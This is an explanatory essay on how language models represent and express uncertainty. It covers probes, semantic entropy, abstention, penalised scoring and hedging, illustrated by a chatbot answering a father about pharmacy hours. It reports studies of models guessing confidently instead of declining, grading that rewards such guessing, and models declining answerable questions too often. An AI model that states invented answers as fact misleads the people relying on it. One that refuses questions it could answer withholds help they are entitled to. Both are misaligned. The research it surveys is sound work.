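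Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested a post-trained model. Its probabilities were badly calibrated, but dividing the raw scores behind them by 2.5, which makes the probabilities less extreme, largely fixed the problem on three tests. This suggests that post-training at the time distorted the scale of the probabilities more than it destroyed the information in them. Today's post-training is much more extensive, so the same correction may not work as well.

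### Semantic entropy

A model that is guessing will often guess differently the next time. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday strongly suggested that it had little basis for any of them. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measure this variation to detect what they call "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling.

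The difficulty is that two answers can differ in wording and agree in meaning. Suppose the father asks five times, in five new chats, when the pharmacy opens, and receives these replies:

- "It opens at 10 am."
- "Today it's open from ten o'clock."
- "The opening time is 10:00."
- "It opens at 9 am."
- "It is closed today."

Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which they have a language model or a smaller specialised program decide. Here the groups have three, one and one members. The semantic entropy is

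H = −Σ p_k × ln p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. (The full version of the method weights each answer by the probability the model gave it.) For the five replies this gives −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.95. If all five had agreed, the entropy would have been 0, and if all five had disagreed it would have been ln 5, about 1.61. A calculation based on exact wording would also have given 1.61, because no two of the sentences are the same, and it would have missed the agreement among the first three.

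Semantic entropy, computed from ten samples per question, had an average AUROC of 0.790 for separating right answers from wrong ones across 30 combinations of models and question sets. P(True) scored 0.698, and an entropy based on wording scored 0.691. The tests used Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, which are now old. Farquhar and colleagues noticed that P(True) improved with model size, so the gap may be smaller today.

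The grouping sometimes goes wrong. For example, some answers to a question about the launch date of a British television service gave the day and others only the year. The program counted these as different meanings and raised a false alarm, although all the answers were correct.

A more serious problem is that a model can repeat the same wrong answer. Sebastian Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions five times, gives the same answer each time, and is right on 90 of them. All 100 answers have an entropy of 0, so the measure cannot rank the ten wrong ones below the others. If the pages a model learned from all list the pharmacy's hours from before it changed owners, the father could ask fifty times and get the same wrong answer. Any method that relies on agreement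 among a model's own answers has the same limit.

### Reading the activations

Sampling treats the model as a box that produces answers. With an openly available model, researchers can also look at its activations, which are the numbers the model computes for each token as it processes text. At each of its layers, or stages of computation, a model may have several thousand of them per token. A linear probe tests whether they contain some piece of information, such as whether the answer will be right. It computes a score

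s = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Researchers choose w and b to fit questions where they know the outcome, and then test the probe on other questions. The weights can be thought of as a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a given set of activations lies along that direction.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used probes to compare a model's accuracy with its stated confidence. They had three small open models answer questions on mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions, and estimated each model's accuracy on a question from 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, before post-training, the best probe's score correlated with accuracy at 0.80, even though the prompt did not mention confidence. A second probe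 predicted the confidence the model stated when asked. On new questions, the first probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

The directions of the two probes were almost unrelated. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions, was below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains good information about its accuracy but does not use it when stating its confidence.

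That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the measurement supports. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle, so a value near zero is expected by default. The probes also used activations from different prompts, one that asked for an answer and one that asked only for a confidence rating. Miao and Ungar also compared the two directions within a single prompt, using averages instead of probes, and the result depended on the prompt. When the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, the similarity reached 0.26. When it solved the problem and gave a rating in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, which means the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were largely opposite. This may help explain the earlier finding that models are less overconfident when they state their confidence in a separate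 prompt, before they answer.

An intervention gives their view better support. Miao and Ungar used a probe to read the model's accuracy, then changed the model's activations during a second run so that its stated confidence would match. This reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. The probe's reading was therefore good enough to correct the stated confidence, at least in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, though a person typing into a chatbot can't make this correction.

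### Does the signal change what the model does?

A probe can find information in a model that the model never uses. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use such information when deciding whether to abstain, or decline to answer.

GPT-4o first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and no way to abstain, and got 63.7% right. Its confidence was measured as the probability it gave to the option it chose, rescaled using other questions to improve calibration. It then answered the same questions with a fifth option for cases where no answer was clearly correct. It chose that option 56.6% of the time, and its accuracy on the rest rose to 69.1%. Its confidence in the first round was by far the best predictor of when it would abstain in the second, with an effect about ten times as large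 as that of the question's difficulty or its topic and wording. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

Prediction does not establish cause, so Kumaran and colleagues also intervened in an open model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations on questions where it was very confident, subtracted the average for questions where it was not, and added the difference to its activations on new questions, a method called steering. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence.

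Part of this large swing comes from how they chose the questions. They defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The steering direction therefore already contained some information about abstention, so adding it was likely to have some effect. In the final experiment, they told models to answer only when their confidence was above a given threshold, such as 70%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, and the confidence measured in the first round still helped predict which questions they answered. Together, the experiments are fairly strong evidence that something like confidence affects whether these models answer.

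That confidence is a weak guide to whether an answer is correct. In Gemma, the activations just before the answer separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.59. When steered most strongly towards low confidence, Gemma answered 33.5% of questions and got 59.2% of those right. When steered most strongly towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. If low confidence had reliably marked the questions Gemma would get wrong, accuracy should have fallen much further when it answered the extra questions.

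One likely reason the probe did poorly here, when Miao and Ungar found a correlation of 0.80, is that the questions differed. Miao and Ungar's probably varied more in difficulty, so a probe could do well by recognising which ones were hard. That helps less with the set Kumaran and colleagues used, which was designed to be difficult throughout. If this explanation is right, the higher figure partly measures how well a model registers difficulty, which was also the worry about P(IK).

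### Confidence as readiness to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared how well a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will commit to an answer with how well it predicts whether the answer is right. Eight models, four of which wrote out their reasoning, answered questions and rated their confidence. In a later prompt, each model saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, so that an imaginary user would see it, or to replace it with "I don't know".

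Stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC that was on average 0.16 higher over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale. The gap was about as large in reasoning models as in the others. The probabilities that the models gave to their answer options had no such gap on average. In the four models without reasoning, these probabilities also separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.51 to 0.68).

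Stated confidence could predict a model's choices better than it predicts correctness even if it were only an estimate of being right. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model commits to an answer whenever its confidence is above 50%, its confidence predicts the choice without error, but it cannot predict correctness without error, because some answers given at 80% are wrong. To account for this, Kumaran used the option probabilities as a measure of the evidence for an answer and removed from stated confidence whatever it shared with them. In the models without reasoning, what remained of the ratings made in words still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but had no relation to correctness (0.49). This is good evidence that stated confidence contains something besides an estimate of being right, provided that the option probabilities capture most of the evidence. They seem to do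 so in the models without reasoning, but they are a poorer measure in reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than they did in four of seven comparisons.

Probes in Gemma 4 31B gave similar results. Kumaran read the model's activations right after it had answered, before any mention of abstaining. One probe predicted whether Gemma would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94, and another predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.66. The two directions were almost exactly at right angles. For the choice to abstain, the activations fell into two clusters, and the smaller one held 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which Gemma later abstained. So the choice was mostly settled by the time Gemma finished answering.

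If the same holds for the chatbot that told the father "90%", the figure is a better indicator of whether the chatbot would repeat its answer than of whether the pharmacy is open. It would still be some evidence that the answer is right, since in every combination of model and question set, the models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points. Models so often answer despite low confidence largely because of how developers score them.

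### Is there a hidden signal to report?

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, dispute the assumption behind all the probe studies that the model already contains information to be read. They tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, on 270 questions. When it had to answer immediately, its stated confidence was barely informative, with an AUROC of 0.56. They made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. With up to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC reached 0.80, and with longer reasoning it came close to the 0.88 they measured for semantic entropy.

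The result for factual questions is the most relevant to practical advice. On these questions, about 200 tokens of reasoning hardly changed accuracy (51% to 53%) but raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.66 to 0.84. The reasoning brought up alternative answers. In an illustrative example, a model asked where Charles Babbage was born first writes Cambridge, then considers London, and returns to Cambridge with 80% confidence.

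Podolak and Verma also gave DeepSeek's reasoning to a separate model, which predicted DeepSeek's final answer and stated confidence. The predicted confidence was about as reliable as DeepSeek's own. The researchers infer that DeepSeek had no hidden signal to draw on, and that its stated confidence only summarised the alternatives it had already written down.

The experiment shows that a reader needs only the written reasoning to do as well as DeepSeek. DeepSeek may still have contained information that neither its stated confidence nor its reasoning expressed, and Podolak and Verma did not examine its activations. Miao and Ungar found such a mismatch in other models. Even without reasoning, the 0.66 on factual questions was better than chance. A model also brings up alternatives such as London because its probabilities are spread over several cities, and that spread is an internal signal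 in the sense used here.

According to both accounts, a confidence figure given straight after a short answer is a poor guide to the model's internal signal, but a better one if the model explores other answers first. The father could ask the chatbot why the pharmacy might be closed before asking how sure it is, although none of these studies tested that exact request.

### What "knowing that it does not know" can mean

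The internal signals in these studies predict errors better than chance, sometimes much better, and there is decent evidence that models use something like them when deciding whether to answer. The sceptic's conclusion is therefore too strong. The phrase "the model knows that it does not know" is often accurate if it means only that the model contains information about its likely errors and that this information affects its behaviour. In this sense, the phrase does not imply awareness, which none of the experiments tested for.

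A model's internal signal about its own knowledge doesn't come from comparing its answer with the facts. Much of the signal may reflect familiarity. A model will have seen a well-known fact many times, and well-known facts are usually true, so a probe for familiarity would score well on most tests of truth. It would fail when the familiar answer is a common misconception. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on a set of questions about such misconceptions when the model could see the possible answers, so familiarity probably doesn't explain the whole signal. But in Kim and Kang's tests, familiar wording raised confidence more than correctness did. A claim that many websites repeat is likely to seem familiar even if nobody has checked it or it is no longer true.

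Better probes would help with familiarity, but verification would still need an outside source. If the pharmacist on Mill Street decides this morning to stay closed and the chatbot runs no search, its parameters and the father's question are the same as they were yesterday. Its activations, the spread of its sampled answers and its P(True) will therefore be the same too, although the correct answer has changed. No reading of the model's internal state could reveal that change, however accurate the method is on average. The father or the software can still use a signal of doubt to decide that the question is worth checking, either against a current notice or by telephone.

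## Guessing versus declining to answer

A chatbot that detects that its answer about the pharmacy's hours is uncertain can run a search. If it has no search tool, or the search finds nothing, it can guess or abstain by replying "I don't know". Chatbots often guess. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three answered incorrectly (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

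The *Nature* paper develops the argument of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. It claims that pretraining on text produces a model that guesses, and that right-or-wrong tests give developers little reason to train the guessing out. The first claim rests on a theorem, while the second is an argument about incentives, supported by less direct evidence.

### Facts that occur once

The theorem uses an estimate by Alan Turing to relate a pretrained model's errors on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, to the share of those facts that occur exactly once in its training text. If a naturalist nets 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species she has netted only once, the next butterfly has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species she has never netted, by Turing's estimate. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in a training text occur only once, roughly 20% of similar questions will be about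 birthdays that never occur in it.

For those birthdays, nothing in the text favours the right date over the other 364. A model could avoid mistakes by writing "I don't know", but pretraining teaches it to write that only about as often as the phrase appears in the training text. People seldom publish a page saying they don't know someone's birthday, so the model writes a date. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a suitable training method would do hardly any worse than the bound, so the estimate is nearly exact in this simplified setting.

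The estimate explains fewer errors than it may seem to. Chatbots have often invented references to books and articles, yet few real references should occur only once, because they usually appear in several places, such as catalogues, authors' web pages and other bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. That is plausible, but it is a separate explanation, and counting facts that occur once does not predict how common such errors will be. A pharmacy's holiday hours are also less arbitrary than a birthday, so a model that has never processed a page about Mill Street can guess "10 to 4" and be right far more often than one time in 365.

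More basically, the theorem applies only to models whose probabilities match their training text. Kalai and colleagues accept that a model that never errs can't match its training text in this way, and they expect good post-training to break the match. This kind of miscalibration is harmless because it concerns how often the model writes certain strings, and a chatbot could have it and still state its confidence accurately when asked. The theorem therefore explains why models guess before post-training, but not why developers release models that still guess.

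### Tests that reward a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests in 2025 and found that nine graded this way. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies from 1 to 10, but the grading instructions may still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false statements.

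OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the document that reports the model's test results and safety measures, contains a clear example. It compares two small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short and mostly obscure factual questions. Kalai and colleagues reproduce the figures:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

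o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, with two more right answers per 100 questions than the newer model. But it also gave almost three times as many wrong answers, an extra 49 per 100 questions. The newer model is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 4% as much harm as a right answer does good (2 ÷ 49). Even so, more than half of the answers the newer model gave were wrong.

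### When answering pays

Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × L

A penalty of L = t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile only when the probability of being correct, p, is above a chosen threshold t. The expected score is then positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t.

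With t = 0.5, the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, so answering is worthwhile when the answer is more likely right than wrong. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, and an answer that is 90% likely to be right only scores the same on average as declining. Ordinary grading is the case t = 0, where there is no penalty and any guess that might be right raises the expected score. The table gives the expected score of answering at each threshold.

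| Chance of being right | t = 0 (no penalty) | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.40 | −0.20 | −5.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.50 |

The chatbot should answer at t = 0.5 and decline at t = 0.9 if its guess about Mill Street has a 60% chance of being right. The threshold has to be chosen according to the harm a wrong answer could do, because the mathematics does not set it. A threshold near one half might be reasonable if a wrong answer would only waste the father a drive, but a question about the dose of his daughter's antibiotic would need a much higher one. Kalai and colleagues make the same point by noting that an invented weight limit for a lift could do far more damage than an invented acronym.

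Because the right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the situation, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty in the prompt, as some examiners do for students. Several Indian entrance exams deduct marks for wrong answers, and the American SAT used to. A model that knows the penalty can in principle do best whatever it is, by guessing when errors carry no penalty and declining when the penalty is high. If the prompt leaves the penalty out, the model has to use the same level of caution in every situation.

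### A trial of the incentive

The *Nature* paper tests the incentive on four models with a simple safeguard. The model answers a SimpleQA question twice, and the same model judges whether the two answers agree. If they agree, the system gives the first answer; otherwise, it declines. The percentages below follow from the scores that Kalai and colleagues report with and without a penalty. The last column gives the penalty per wrong answer above which the safeguard raises the score. This equals the number of right answers lost divided by the number of wrong answers avoided.

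| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% | 0.30 |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the four models and one third for Claude. It also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the prompt, the system with the safeguard scored higher at every penalty for wrong answers they tried, including zero. The result at zero slightly overstates the safeguard's benefit, because for that test the researchers replaced it with a different step, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined.

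This trial shows what a developer who cared only about accuracy would do, but it doesn't show that developers behave this way. Kalai and colleagues did not compare models that developers had built under different scoring rules. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, which is some evidence against the strongest reading of their claim. Guessing may also have other causes. For example, human trainers who rank replies might prefer a confident answer to "I don't know" even if nobody published a leaderboard.

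Another difficulty, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. The father, for example, only asks whether the pharmacy is open. A model that declines appropriately when a prompt states the penalty may go back to guessing when it doesn't, so the proposal would improve the tests more directly than the chatbot. Still, the claim about grading seems right in a modest form. Accuracy scores make a model that declines look worse than it is, which is a good reason to stop using them alone.

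### AA-Omniscience and the hallucination rate

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models independently, penalises guesses. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. They test what a model can recall, and Artificial Analysis argues that recall matters even when a model can search, because the model has to know what to search for. For example, a programmer who asks about "MCP" probably means the Model Context Protocol, but a model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence".

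The results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* gives three measures:

- Accuracy = right answers ÷ all questions
- Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)
- Index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that always declines to answer scores 0. Wrong answers carry the 1-point penalty used in the derivation above, so answering raises the expected score when the answer is more likely right than wrong.

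On the board of early September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43. Its wrong answers must therefore have made up 67 − 43 = 24% of all questions. That leaves 9% that it did not attempt or answered only in part. Its hallucination rate was 24 ÷ (24 + 9), or about 73%. Someone who reads that figure quickly might conclude that three quarters of Fable's answers are false. In fact it gave a full answer to about 91% of the questions, and 24 ÷ 91, or about one in four, were wrong. The 73% means that when Fable did not produce the right answer, it usually produced a wrong one instead of declining. (Artificial Analysis rounds its scores, so these derived figures could be off by a few points.)

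A low hallucination rate also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has much knowledge. The lowest rate on the same board was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably has little. Kalai and colleagues point out that a lack of knowledge can be easy to recognise. A model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one that has learned some has to judge whether it has learned enough to answer.

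The same arithmetic works for Artificial Analysis's older leaderboards, which listed two versions of Gemini 3 and later added GPT-5.5, and for its newest one. The last two columns are derived.

| Model | Accuracy | Index | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56% | 16 | 40% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 33 | 22% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
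| Claude Fable 5.1, early September | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, newest board | 68% | 46 | 22% | 69% |

The most informative comparison is between the two Gemini models, where accuracy fell by one point and wrong answers fell by 18. Google evidently got its model to decline far more of the questions it would have got wrong, while still answering almost as many correctly. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on its board but came third on the index, so a penalty as small as 1 point is enough to change which model looks best.

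GPT-6 Astra led the early September leaderboard, with an index of 44 at its "high" reasoning setting and 43 at "xhigh". Its accuracy was at most 65%, lower than that of the two most accurate entries. At the "high" setting, it therefore answered at most 21% of the questions wrong and had a hallucination rate of at most 60%. It made fewer errors than Fable 5.1 but also got fewer questions right.

Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September, has the lowest hallucination rate on the newest board, so it is less likely than Astra to give a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the index with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Neither Argon nor Astra is in the top three, so both score 46 or less. Fable's index rose by three points between the boards although its name and setting stayed the same, which suggests that Artificial Analysis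 changed or repeated part of the test. A gap of two or three points between models on different boards is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Scores on this test have risen quickly. At its launch in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

### Do models follow a stated penalty?

If developers adopted tests with stated penalties for wrong answers, models would need to use the penalty when deciding whether to answer. The four models in the *Nature* study did so to some extent. They declined more often as the penalty rose, and stating a penalty of 1 point improved every model's score under that penalty, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, without the safeguard, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. At a penalty of 9, a score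 below zero means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated the threshold, and half the time it also contained the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At a threshold of 0.75, adding that line raised the share of questions the models declined from 20% to 91%. With the line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the models also declined slightly less often at the higher threshold, when they should have declined more often.

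The line suggesting that the models could abstain raised the share of abstentions from 4% to 54% even when the prompt didn't mention scoring. So these models responded mostly to that suggestion, and hardly at all to the penalty for an error. A researcher who saw only the 91% abstention under a strict rule might easily conclude, mistakenly, that the models were following the rule.

One possible explanation is that the models had no good estimate of their own accuracy to compare with the threshold. To test this, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average was 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored higher, at 0.46 and 0.31, but when they had to answer real questions, raising the threshold still changed their abstention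 rate by only about three points.

The frontier models in the *Nature* study were much larger and did respond, so Moon's result should not be taken to describe current chatbots. Models can also decline too often. Moon notes that in the experiments by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when told to answer at any confidence above 10%. A model that declines too often at low thresholds and answers too often at high ones is adjusting in the right direction, but by too little.

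Training on stated thresholds has had mixed results. Moon trained one 7-billion-parameter model to decline questions according to a threshold. At 0.75, which was not used in training, the model answered only 1% of questions, but adding the irrelevant instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that to over 93%.

### Why a model commits to an answer

Models often contain some signal that they are likely to be wrong, yet they answer anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism for this in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. A question was unanswerable if nobody knows the answer or if the text supplied with the question did not contain it.

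Just before each model wrote its first token, Nguyen and colleagues took its highest score for any token that could begin an answer and subtracted its highest score for any token that could begin a reply such as "I don't know". A positive difference predicted that the model would answer, and a negative one that it would decline. These predictions were correct in 97.6% of cases. On average, the difference was positive for 27% of the questions that had no answer.

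They then looked for the parts of each model that produce the difference. They attached an adjustable dial to every component and used an optimisation procedure to find settings that raised the difference on answerable questions and lowered it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to turn all the dials up and, separately, to turn them all down. The components that mattered were those whose dials resisted this pressure, and they made up 5.2% of the total in the median model. Components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured declining tended to act later and were often too weak to reverse the lead that answering had built up.

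Weak late signals are probably not the whole problem, because strengthening them mostly exchanged one error for another. When Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of the components that favoured declining by up to three, the models answered 19.7% of the unanswerable questions instead of 29.6%, but they also declined 41.5% of the answerable ones instead of 32.0%. The researchers also found that switching off the components that favoured answering made the models more likely to answer. They think these components also help to distinguish the two kinds of question. This is a reasonable explanation, but it suggests that the picture of early components promoting answers and later ones holding them back is too simple.

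A separate small network that read the components individually decided correctly on 81.4% of questions, 12.2 percentage points more than the models did, and wrongly declined only 12.7% of answerable ones. This suggests that the models compute useful information about whether a question has an answer but lose some of it when they add the components together. The study covered only errors on unanswerable questions, so it doesn't show whether the same mechanism operates when an answer exists but the model lacks it, as with the pharmacy's hours.

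Training models to reason may also make them guess more often. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that such training improved the calibration of stated confidence on reasoning tasks, but that reasoning models said "I don't know" significantly less often on factual tests. One likely cause is that developers train reasoning mostly on problems with a definite solution, where declining never earns a reward. The effect appeared in small models, and reasoning does not always produce it. For example, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini both write out their reasoning, but o4-mini declined 1% of the SimpleQA questions while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%.

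### The cost of declining too often

A model that declines every question avoids misleading people but is no help to them. The correct answers a model withholds are hard to count because nobody sees them, but the *Nature* study provides a rough estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. With an ordinary prompt, the model declined about 33% of the SimpleQA questions and got 37% right. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty and it should always guess, it got 46% right. If its other answers stayed much the same, it could have correctly answered about a quarter of the questions it had declined (9 of 33 percentage points).

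Guessing on all 33 questions would have given Claude about 9 more right answers and 24 more wrong ones. That makes guessing worse than declining if a wrong answer does more than about 0.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which is probably the case for most questions about medicines but not for most pub quizzes. Claude's level of caution looks sensible for practical advice, at least on questions as obscure as these.

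The better way to reduce wrong answers is to choose more accurately which questions to decline, which need not mean declining more of them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) compares two ways to do this with Qwen3-14B, an open model. The first trains the model itself, with rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones. The second leaves the model's answers unchanged and trains a second copy of the model to judge which of them to show. The baseline is P(True), the model's own probability that its answer is true, recalibrated on other questions.

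Training the model itself gave no consistent improvement, but the trained judge did much better than the baseline on trivia questions. It showed answers to 30.9% of the questions, compared with 20.2% for the baseline, and 14.5% of the answers it showed were wrong, compared with 23.0%. Per 100 questions, that is about 26 right answers instead of 16, with between four and five wrong ones in both cases.

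On a second set of questions, the judge still beat the baseline but scored below a system that always declined. Moon had a similar result with a corrected P(True) score and a threshold applied by separate software. When he set the correction using questions of the same kind, the system answered 46% of them at a threshold of 0.5 and got 71% of those right. Models told that they could abstain had answered only 7%. When he set the correction on one collection of trivia and applied it to another that included many obscure subjects, the system did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than one that always declined. A company that wanted its chatbot to decline sensibly about pharmacies would therefore need many checked answers about pharmacies.

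How much a person loses from an "I don't know" also depends on what they can do next. The father can telephone Mill Street, so a refusal delays him by a minute, but someone on a mountain with no signal may have nobody else to ask. A chatbot can help by saying who would know, or by giving the part of the answer it has good grounds for. Kalai and colleagues concede that a system with only three outcomes (right, wrong and declined) has no place for a reply such as "probably 10 to 4, but ring first".

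## Hedging and the wording of uncertainty

A hedge is wording that signals doubt, as in "Probably 10 to 4, but ring first." This answer gives the father a best guess along with a warning, whereas "I don't know" gives him only the warning. How much the warning helps depends on when the chatbot uses it.

People use "hedging" for at least four kinds of wording:

- A hedge that varies with the chance of error. The chatbot writes "I think it's 10 to 4, but I'm not sure" more often when its answer is wrong than when it is right.
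- A blanket disclaimer. Every reply ends with "Opening hours may vary, so please check."
- Vagueness that avoids a claim. The chatbot replies, "Many pharmacies keep shorter hours on public holidays."
- A specific condition. To a question about travel, the chatbot replies, "You can use this passport unless it expires within six months."

The vague reply is true whatever the father finds on Mill Street, but it doesn't answer his question. The passport reply makes a claim and states the fact that the claim depends on.

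A single reply doesn't show whether "I think" reflects the chance of error or is a habit. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that computational research on hedges has not distinguished "performed hesitancy" from genuine signals of doubt. As with stated confidence, telling them apart requires checking many answers and counting how often the wording appears in wrong answers and in right ones.

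### When a hedge carries information

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about opening hours and gets 80 right. It hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, which makes 12 wrong answers and 8 right ones with a hedge. The chance that a hedged answer is wrong is

P(wrong | hedged) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

The other 80 answers have no hedge, and 8 of them (10%) are wrong. Before the father reads the wording, an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong. Afterward, he can put the chance at 60% if the answer is hedged and 10% if it is not.

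Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers are wrong. If it hedges on every answer, a user who sees a hedge still faces a 20% chance of error. Hedging less often does not help by itself. If the chatbot hedged on 30% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, the chance of error would still be 20% with or without a hedge. A hedge is informative only if the two rates differ.

To be useful, a hedge also has to affect what he does. Suppose ringing the pharmacy takes ten minutes and a wasted journey takes forty. Over 100 such questions, he would lose 800 minutes to wasted journeys if he never rang, and spend 1,000 minutes on calls if he always did. If he rang only when the chatbot hedged, he would spend 200 minutes on calls and lose 320 to the eight wrong answers that had no hedge, a total of 520. But if a call took two minutes, he would do best to ring every time, and the hedge, though just as informative,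 would be no use to him.

A hedge means different things on different subjects, even when the chatbot's hedging habit is the same, because the chatbot is right more often on some subjects than on others. The table keeps the hedging rates at 60% and 10% and changes only how often the chatbot is right.

| Answers that are right | Hedged answers that are wrong | Unhedged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
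| 95% | 24% | 2% |
| 80% | 60% | 10% |
| 50% | 86% | 31% |

Someone who has found a chatbot's plain statements nearly always right on easy questions would be badly misled by them on a subject where the chatbot is right half the time.

### Faithful calibration

These calculations require knowing which answers are right. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the doubt a model expresses in words with its internal signal. Agreement between the two is called faithful calibration. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) measured it for 16 models on ten sets of questions.

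They used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to split each reply into separate claims and rate how decisively the reply stated each one, from 0 to 1. They then had the tested model answer the same question 20 more times. Gemini judged whether each new reply supported the original claim, and the share that did served as the model's internal confidence, with unclear cases counting half. The score for a reply with N claims is

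F = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |dec_n − conf_n|

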